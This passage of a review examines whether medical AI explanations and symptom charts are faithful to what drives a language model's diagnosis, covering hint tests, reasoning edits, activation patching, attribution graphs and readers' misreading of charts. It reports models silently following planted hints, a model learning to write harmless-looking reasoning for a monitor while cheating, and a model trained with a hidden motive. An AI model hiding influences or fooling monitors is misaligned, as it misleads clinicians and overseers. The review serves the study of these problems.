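| Cutting it short | "Night sweats and weight loss suggest a chronic infection." | The answer may change |
| Adding a mistake | "Night sweats and weight loss suggest an allergy." | The answer changes to fit the mistake |
| Replacing it with filler | "..." | The answer may change |
| Paraphrasing it | The same content in other words | The answer stays the same |

Paraphrasing the written reasoning tests whether its exact wording carries hidden information. Lanham and colleagues concluded that any such information was not an important source of the accuracy that models gain from reasoning.

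*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts these tests to score single answers. Everything after a certain step is replaced with filler, and if the answer stays the same, the replaced reasoning counts as unfaithful. In the invented case, if the model would already answer tuberculosis after the sentence about night sweats and weight loss, the sentence about the cough counts as unfaithful, even if it describes a real but smaller influence.

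A more informative version changes one detail and predicts the new answer in advance. The reviewer can give a helper LLM this prompt:

> Below is a model's reasoning about a patient. Change exactly one clinical detail and leave everything else as it is. Then name the diagnosis that a reader would expect from the edited reasoning alone.

The reviewer should first cut the words "so tuberculosis is most likely", because the model could otherwise copy its answer from them. The helper might then change "a chronic infection" to "a lymphoma". The reviewer replaces the model's reasoning with the edited text, adds "The most likely diagnosis is", and lets the model finish the sentence. If it writes "lymphoma", the reasoning influences the diagnosis. If it still writes "tuberculosis", it can reach that diagnosis without the original sentence.

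In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) used such a procedure on the models LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, which each answered 1,000 questions about X-rays and scans. The main results cover the roughly half of the questions that had short fixed answers, mostly yes or no. GPT-4o mini edited one detail of the reasoning, such as the size of a lesion or the side of the body.

| Test | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
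|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed an edit placed in the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answers that followed the same edit presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning was only reworded | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Answers that followed an edit about whether something was present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Answers that followed an edit swapping the side of the body | 17.2% | 47.4% |

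The last three rows also refer to text placed in the model's own reasoning. The low figures for rewording show that the models were not reacting to just any change. The figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions. LLaVA-Med followed left-right edits less often than any other kind. MedGemma did too when the edits were presented as outside evidence, but within its own reasoning it followed edits about density (38.5%) and location (42.1%) even less often. Mistakes about left and right matter because they can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

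The high figures are easier to achieve than they look. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, for example a remark that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing that remark almost determines the answer. The test shows that the models used their written reasoning, but they may have written it for reasons that have little to do with the image. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the edits as outside evidence and replaced the image with a plain grey one, the answers differed from the originals more often, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma.

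In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist give models real, blank and shuffled medical images and count the cases in which a model describes visual findings even though its answer does not depend on the image. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that on several sets of medical image questions, models often did worse with chain-of-thought than when they answered directly.

LLaVA-Med followed the edits in 73.5% of cases when they were placed in its own reasoning, but in only 16% when the same text appeared in the prompt as "Your own earlier finding". Many suppliers of commercial systems do not let customers insert text into the model's reasoning. A hospital that has to paste the edited text into an ordinary prompt may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects the model's answers.

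### Planting a cue

Editing the text cannot expose an influence that the text never mentions. For that, a tester can plant a cue that favours a particular wrong answer and check whether the explanation admits its use. The prompt for the invented patient could be:

> A patient has night sweats, weight loss and a cough. The referring doctor thinks this is asthma. Explain your reasoning step by step, then name the most likely diagnosis.

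The reviewer runs the case many times with and without the middle sentence, which gives the referring doctor's opinion. If the model names asthma in 80% of runs with that sentence and 10% without it, the opinion caused most of the asthma diagnoses in the runs that included it, and a complete explanation would mention it. The model might instead write, "A persistent cough is typical of asthma." A radar chart made from that explanation would give the cough the longest spoke and omit the doctor's opinion.

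Barez and colleagues recount an early study by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave reasons for the chosen answers but never mentioned the pattern.

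Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the prompt contained an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans (2025) found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Training for reasoning therefore seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's different scores in the two studies suggest that the result also depends on which hints the researchers use and how they grade the replies.

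Ji, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a much larger medical test, *MedOmni-45°*. They wrote or collected 1,804 multiple-choice questions and added seven kinds of hint to each, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, an answer hidden in metadata and a reminder of the model's own earlier reply. Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options. Seven models answered every version, producing about 189,000 responses, and another LLM judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

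QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged some hints 84% of the time, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 20% and 30%. When the hint was metadata or a reminder of an earlier reply, the average across models fell below 10%. These two types of hint deserve attention in a hospital, where records are full of codes and templates and a system may reread its own previous suggestion. OpenAI's o4-mini-high resisted hints well but often did not show its reasoning, so Ji and colleagues left it out of this part of the comparison.

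Ji and colleagues' printed formula for scoring how often a model acknowledges hints divides by all cases, but their graphs show the rate among only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. If a model switches in 20 of 100 cases and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 20, the formula gives 10%, while the conditional rate is 50%. A model that nearly always resisted hints would score badly by the formula because it would have few switches to acknowledge. Ji and colleagues also report that more accurate models scored lower on safety, with a correlation of −0.53, but seven models are too few to establish such a trend.

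In their late-2026 review, Barez and colleagues still report that reasoning-trained models fail to mention about 40% of hints. The models in these published tests date from 2025 or earlier. If a product uses a newer model, the hospital or its supplier would have to plant hints in its own cases to measure how often the model fails to mention them.

### Three commercial models on medical questions

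Jiang and colleagues say faithfulness has the weakest coverage of any part of clinical reasoning evaluation. They found only one clinical study that removed the evidence behind stated reasoning steps. In that study, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions.

In the removal test, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a passage copied word for word from the question. The researchers replaced one quoted passage at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. They deleted patient findings but did not alter the reasoning, so the test has the same problem with redundant evidence as other deletion tests. In the wrong-hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning.

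| Result | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before any removal | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that spoiled a correct answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Correct answers with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
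| Replies to wrong hints that acknowledged the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Removing a passage changed the answer only about one time in ten. Afolabi and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the steps' influence, because they removed one passage at a time. The remaining text can repeat the removed information. In their example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, which point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. After they redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", the model could still read in the next sentence that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The redaction removed almost no information, so an unchanged answer would be little evidence of whether the infections mattered.

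Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is fragile because the correction rates are based only on the questions each model first got wrong, which number 8 for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. One question can change ChatGPT's rate by 12.5 percentage points. Like Bolla and colleagues, the researchers report no control with unaltered questions, and asking again could have corrected some answers by chance.

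The removals made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Per 100 ChatGPT answers, 5% of the 92 correct ones is a loss of 4.6, and 31% of the 8 wrong ones is a gain of 2.5, which matches the reported fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation for Claude gives a fall of about 7.5 points, which is consistent with the eight-point fall in the paper's appendix but not the one-point fall in its main text.

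The hint results are much stronger evidence. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points, far more than chance could explain, and ChatGPT and Gemini never acknowledged the hint in recognisable words. Claude acknowledged it in 51 of 100 replies, but followed it in about 80% of cases whether or not it acknowledged it. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. They also checked only the few sentences that the prompt requested, and the models could have considered the hint in longer reasoning that a doctor reading the display would not see.

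Some planted cues have little effect on a model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues repeated Turpin's test by placing the correct option at B in all the examples. When the right answer was elsewhere, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the position, but this doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful, because the position had hardly any effect. A planted-cue test should therefore count only the cases in which the cue changed the answer.

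Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten lay people rate the models' replies to 30 posts from a medical forum. The physicians scored logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm from 1 to 5, and the lay people scored how trustworthy, actionable and easy to understand the replies were. The physicians rated ChatGPT's accuracy at 4.03, Claude's at 3.65 and Gemini's at 3.49. The lay people's trust ratings barely differed, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

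Physicians' ratings of accuracy correlated with lay people's trust at 0.47 for Gemini, but at 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT replies that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37). The researchers calculated 45 such correlations from 30 replies per model. Eight were significant at the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce about two, so the individual figures are uncertain. The ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the raters saw short replies to prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

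### False or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues consider an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that the model followed. They require a faithful explanation to identify every critical cause of the answer. If a hint determined the answer but the explanation attributes it to the cough, the explanation describes a decision process that did not take place.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. An LLM performs a vast number of calculations in parallel, so any short text about them must leave most out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models on general-knowledge questions. In at least 80% of cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then tested the same explanations in other ways.

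Replacing the whole explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In those cases, the text had affected the answer even though it left out the hint. In most settings, though, the majority of answers stayed the same without the explanation.

They also sampled the reasoning up to 128 times per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

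1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If two of ten runs mention the referring doctor's opinion, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen runs mentions it is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. For the small models, the chance stayed close to zero when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of the examples.

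Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But the formula's result rises with the number of runs, k, whenever any run mentions the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of runs would reach 89% after 16 runs, yet a doctor normally sees one explanation. The LLM that judged the explanations was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. False alarms accumulate over repeated samples, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of explanations would flag at least one in a set of 16 more than half the time.

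Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many questions, and the "hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the invented patient's probability of asthma starts at 0.1. Adding the referring doctor's opinion while keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Removing the opinion but keeping the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. Much of the doctor's influence would then have come through the sentence about the persistent cough, which doesn't mention him.

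With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, so the written reasoning helped produce the decision. But such reasoning still leaves out where the decision came from. A doctor who reads that a persistent cough is typical of asthma would weigh it as a second opinion, when the model was repeating the opinion of the colleague who referred the patient.

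The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all explanations are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that some omissions leave an explanation "lossy, not false". They disagree more about how much an omitted hint proves. Barez and colleagues also consider any notable rate of omission dangerous in medicine.

A similar disagreement concerns steps that a model can do without. Barez and colleagues argue that if a step can be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer, the step was irrelevant. Their example is a model that still gets 12 for the square root of 144 after a tester deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". But they also explain that a model can have several routes to the same answer, so another can take over when one is blocked. In the invented case, cutting the sentence about night sweats leaves the night sweats in the patient's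 description, where the model can read them again. If the answer stays the same after the cut, the sentence was not necessary, but the model may still have used it.

Barez and colleagues defend demanding more of software than of doctors, because a doctor's account can be checked against documents and doctors answer to a licensing body. They are replying to the objection that this is unfair because doctors also rationalise their decisions. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims. In one experiment they cite, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and it learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. Training models to mention planted hints could fail in a related way, by teaching them to report only the kinds of hint used in tests. Zaman and Srivastava recommend rewarding models for disclosing real influences instead.

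An omission that only makes written reasoning incomplete can make a chart false. The sentence "Night sweats and weight loss suggest a chronic infection" can be true even if the clinic's letterhead also influenced the model. But if software converts that sentence into weights that add up to 100, the chart implies that the letterhead had no influence, which is false. A developer who can't rule out other influences could remove the requirement that the weights add up to 100 and label the chart "findings mentioned in the model's reasoning".

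## Checking an explanation against the model's internal activity

Two models can respond identically to every change in a patient's description and still compute their answers differently. For the invented patient, either night sweats or weight loss might activate one model's internal representation of chronic infection, which then raises the probability of tuberculosis. In another model, each finding might raise the probability directly. Both models would give the same eight probabilities, so no deletion test could tell them apart. The sentence "Night sweats and weight loss suggest a chronic infection" would describe only the first model. Input-output tests also cannot show whether a model represented lymphoma and ranked it low or never represented it.

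A tester who has the model's parameters can look for such steps. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The tester can record these numbers, or overwrite some of them while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

### Probes and patching

A probe is a small program that predicts a fact about the patient from the activations. A tester can build a simple one for night sweats as follows.

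1. Run the model on many notes, half of which mention night sweats, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations for each half and subtract one average from the other.
3. For a new note, multiply each activation by the corresponding difference and add up the results.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per note, with averages of (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for notes with night sweats and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for the others. The differences are (0.6, 0, 0.3), and the probe scores a note by multiplying each activation by the matching difference and adding the results. A new note with activations (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.51. The first average scores 0.60 and the second 0.15, so the new note is closer to the first and the probe classifies it as having night sweats.

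Activation patching tests whether the model uses such information, by copying activations from one run into another. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, measure the effect as

P = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_original − LD_altered)

where LD is the difference between the model's raw scores for two competing answers, such as angina and pneumonia. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the invented patient, tuberculosis has 0.7 and viral infection 0.2, so LD is ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25. The tester then changes both key findings to "sleeps well" and "stable weight". If the two probabilities become 0.2 and 0.7, LD falls to −1.25. Finally, the tester runs the altered note again but overwrites the activations at "sleeps well" with those recorded at "night sweats". If the first probabilities return,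 P is 1. If the two diseases come out equal, P is 0.5.

In this model either finding is enough for the diagnosis, so restoring either one gives 1, while restoring the cough gives 0. Patching in the opposite direction would be misleading. Putting the "sleeps well" activations into the original run would change nothing, because weight loss alone would still produce the diagnosis.

### Attribution graphs

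Attribution graphs help researchers find the steps in a model's computation, whereas patching tests places that the tester has already chosen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A single unit in an LLM often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for part of the model that is easier to interpret. Only a few of the substitute's units, called features, are active at once, and researchers label each one by looking at texts that activate it. For one prompt, the software calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, and drops the weak links. The researchers then group related features by hand.

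The resulting graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

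The methods differ in what they could establish about the long spoke for night sweats in the radar chart.

| Method | Result in favour of the spoke | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | It detects night sweats, which is necessary but doesn't show that the model used them | It fails at every layer, though the information may be in a form the probe misses |
| Activation patching | Restoring the night sweats brings back the tuberculosis answer | Restoring them does nothing, while restoring the cough brings it back |
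| Attribution graph | A strong path leads from night sweats to tuberculosis, and suppressing it changes the answer | The main path starts elsewhere, for example at the clinic's letterhead |

### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also applied the method to a medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom it would check for, and it answered "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure.

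Features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered, although the word does not occur in the prompt. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, a reasonable alternative given the pain and the enzyme levels. In the graph, the findings activated the preeclampsia features, which activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two likely answers. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to preeclampsia, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings.

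The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an internal representation of preeclampsia. It also supports the model's written rationale that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia.

The evidence is less complete for a symptom chart. A chart that gave the pain the longest bar would conflict with the graph. But the experiment tested only the step from preeclampsia to the answer, so the ranking of pregnancy above blood pressure remains untested. A reviewer could test it by patching each finding separately.

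Lindsey and colleagues give three more medical examples, including one in which they could not confirm the model's sensible rationale. A 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Its stated rationale is that chest pain could point to a heart attack or similar emergency and would change the urgency of the case. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, received only weak input from any listed symptom. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of a heart attack influenced its answer.

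The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They don't say what percentage the graph captured in the preeclampsia case, which they chose for its textbook symptoms. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model drew information from one part of the note rather than another.

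Feature labels are another source of error. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. A "preeclampsia" feature could respond to complications of pregnancy in general. The model's switch to a gallbladder symptom makes this less of a concern here, but a chart that printed the label would not show the uncertainty.

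### Information that is present and information that is used

A model can hold information that does not influence its answer. In the sepsis study by Gao and colleagues, probes (classifiers trained on Llama 3's internal activity) detected information about the patients that did not reach the model's answers. A chart based on a probe can therefore show information that the model could have used but did not.

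Marinescu and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B. To find where medical information is present, they measured how well the activations for related prompts cluster at each layer. The score for a prompt is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. For example, if a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. To find where the model uses the information, they patched layers and removed them one at a time, and used GPT-4o to grade how much the answers worsened. As a fourth method, they measured how sensitive the output was to each layer's parameters.

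In maps of the combined results for Llama 3.3, which has 80 layers, age appears mainly in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. The evidence on diseases points to layers 0 to 5 or perhaps 27 to 37. These ranges are too coarse to check a bar in the chart for one patient's diagnosis. Removing a layer can also damage the model's grammar or general knowledge, so a worse answer doesn't prove that the layer processes information about diseases.

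The maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. At layer 37 of Llama 3.3, the activations jump between ages 17 and 18, as if the model sorted patients into minors and adults. For several diseases, the activations for late stages are closer to those for a healthy person than the activations for some earlier stages are. Either pattern could distort a diagnosis unless later layers correct it. Changing "17" to "18" in otherwise identical notes would show whether the jump affects the answer, and patching layer 37 would show whether the effect passes through that layer.

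### Testing the tests

A faithfulness test can itself be wrong. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score:

D(F) = P( F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v )

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers need pairs of explanations for which they already know which one is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such pairs by editing models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of a model the false fact that she is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

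They scored several tests on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four kinds of question, giving eight measurements per test. Some tests alter the written reasoning, as described in the previous section. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.

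| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Scores above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.32 | 0.94 | 6 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.35 | 0.90 | 5 of 8 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.41 | 0.60 | 4 of 8 |
| Replacing the reasoning with filler | 0.27 | 0.82 | 4 of 8 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2 of 8 |
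| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 of 8 |
| Inserting a word into the input | 0 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

The paraphrasing test was the most consistent, with five of its eight scores significantly better than chance, but at best it identified the faithful explanation only 61% of the time. The filler test did much better on simple facts with Qwen (0.82) but much worse than chance on the same questions with Gemma (0.28), so a hospital can't assume that a test validated on one model will work on another. No test was significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

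CC-SHAP's highest scores, 0.94 and 0.90, come from analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to France". Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. For the analogies, the models did so less than half the time. Those edits may have failed, in which case nobody knows which explanation was faithful.

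The scores near zero also need careful interpretation, because simulatability and word insertion give yes-or-no results. Both explanations often get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. If the results were coin tosses, the score would be 0.25, because the first explanation would beat the second in one case out of four. A benchmark of 0.50 is therefore too strict for such tests, although a test that nearly always ties still doesn't help in choosing between explanations. Measuring the size of the change in probability avoids most ties. On the simple facts, this raised Qwen's score for the filler test from 0.01 to 0.82, which supports Siegel and colleagues' case for measuring the whole shift.

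These experiments used short explanations of everyday facts, mostly with the false fact placed in the prompt. A developer could run a medical version by training a copy of a diagnostic model to diagnose tuberculosis whenever a note has a certain letterhead. A sound test should then rank a chart with a long bar for the letterhead above one with a long bar for night sweats.

### Turning activity into text

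By late 2026, the large laboratories had moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from reverse-engineering to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model diagnosed patients, the paragraph beside the chart could leave out more of what produced the answer.

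Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account. *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90% of the neuron responses in Qwen3-32B serve one main function. Even if that estimate is correct, someone would still have to trace how thousands of these responses combine to produce one diagnosis.

Anthropic has made more practical progress with tools that translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns a list of activations, h, into a description. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the list, as ĥ. Training rewards both for an accurate result, measured by

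FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average list and E means the average over many examples. The tools reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the remaining error is 20% to 40% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

A description can score well and still be false. The formula does not require a reader and the second copy to interpret the text the same way, although the researchers' choice of starting point helps keep it readable. The descriptions also contain invented details. One about a rabbit rhyme quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. The general theme is usually right, so a description of the tuberculosis case might correctly mention a lung infection but add a fever the patient never had. A doctor could catch the fever by reading the note, but could not check a claim about the model's reasoning that way.

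The researchers tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned that word. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

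Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the paper's tool, compared with less than 3% without it. In December, Lindsey reported that Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its working systems, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Their output can include invented details, which would look like measurements if a chart turned them into symptom weights.

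Tools called lenses, which take fewer resources to use, list the concepts that a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved lens as an early result and provide a demonstration on an open Qwen model. A reviewer could use a lens to see whether "lymphoma" appears while the model processes the invented case. If it does, the reviewer would still need patching to test whether it affected the ranking.

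### Models that a hospital cannot inspect

Hospitals that use a closed commercial model send it text and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities. They can run deletion and planted-cue tests, but they cannot probe the model, patch it or draw an attribution graph. The supplier has the access to do these things, but may still be unable to explain a diagnosis. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that Anthropic's researchers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

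Outside inspection may become more common. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's figures, so a hospital can't expect them to check its diagnostic charts.

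If a supplier claims to have evidence from inside the model, a hospital can ask which version it tested, how many cases it tried and how many gave a clear result, because a single convincing graph could be the one success among four attempts. The supplier should also say whether it changed the original model's activations or only studied a substitute model.

The alternative is a model with public parameters, which the hospital or an outside laboratory can examine directly. Kang and colleagues built their charting platform on one such model, Llama 3.1. However, an analysis of an open model applies only to that model, so it can't explain a closed model's diagnoses.

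## Whether clinicians and patients read the charts correctly

Readers can misunderstand a chart even when it is faithful. For example, the doctor might think the 0.25 bar for night sweats in the Shapley chart means that removing them would lower the probability by 0.25. Developers also have to find out what people conclude from the chart, because more testing of the model would not prevent this mistake.

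Many developers instead ask users whether a chart is clear, or which of several charts they prefer, but the answers can be misleading. In an experiment reported in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 20 people answered questions about LIME and SHAP charts for two cases. Fifteen found the second case easier, and one said it was now clear how to use the charts, but none of the 15 answered the second case's questions correctly.

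### A reading test

A reading test measures how accurately people read a chart by asking them questions that have right answers while they look at it. Some questions should be about a single value and some about a comparison. Others should be about things the chart doesn't show, because people often read more into a chart than it contains. For the invented patient's bar chart and radar chart, readers could judge these statements as "true", "false" or "can't tell from the charts".

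| Statement | What it tests | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives viral infection 20% | Single value | True |
| The bar for tuberculosis is twice as long as the bar for viral infection | Comparison | False |
| The model gave weight loss more weight than the cough | Comparison | True |
| Without the night sweats, the system would no longer put tuberculosis first | Limits of the chart | Can't tell |
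| The system considered lymphoma and rejected it | Limits of the chart | Can't tell |
| If the patient has tuberculosis, it is severe | Limits of the chart | Can't tell |

A developer could run the test as follows.

1. Recruit the people who will use the display. If patients will see it, include some with little schooling.
2. Assign each person at random to one version of the chart, or to a sentence with the same numbers.
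3. Give them only the instructions that real users will get.
4. Show the statements in random order, and ask how sure people are of each answer.
5. Report the three kinds of question separately, and count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

A handful of users is too few to estimate how often people read a chart correctly. If nine out of 12 people answer a question correctly, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 90%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to about 66% to 83%.

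In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases, and asked them questions of this kind. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers chose models simple enough to guarantee faithful explanations, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused wrong answers.

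One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement, such as glucose or body mass index, was to the model overall. 68% of people correctly judged a statement about something the chart showed, such as which measurement was most important. Another statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction, so the right answer was "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues' regression results imply that only about 20% chose it, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. People who misread the chart in this way were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Each person judged only one statement of each kind per chart, so the percentages may depend on the wording.

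### Bars, lines, radar charts and plain text

The clearest comparison of bar and radar charts comes from a study of health scores that did not involve AI. In *Making sense of PROM outcomes*, Limmen, van Muilekom and colleagues (2026) tested 558 children aged 8 to 18 in the Netherlands, nearly all from the general population. The children looked at charts of a person's questionnaire scores in five areas, including sleep, school and friendships, and had to say whether the person had improved or got worse between two dates.

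| Chart | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Clarity rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 79% | 15% | 6% | 7.9 |
| Balloons | 61% | 22% | 18% | 6.8 |
| Lines | 58% | 24% | 18% | 6.8 |
| Radar | 41% | 23% | 37% | 5.3 |

The radar chart did worst mainly because more than a third of the children gave up on it. Children gave about as many wrong answers with it as with the line chart. But among those who answered, only 64% read the radar chart correctly, compared with 84% for the bar chart. In interviews, children blamed its shape and crossing lines.

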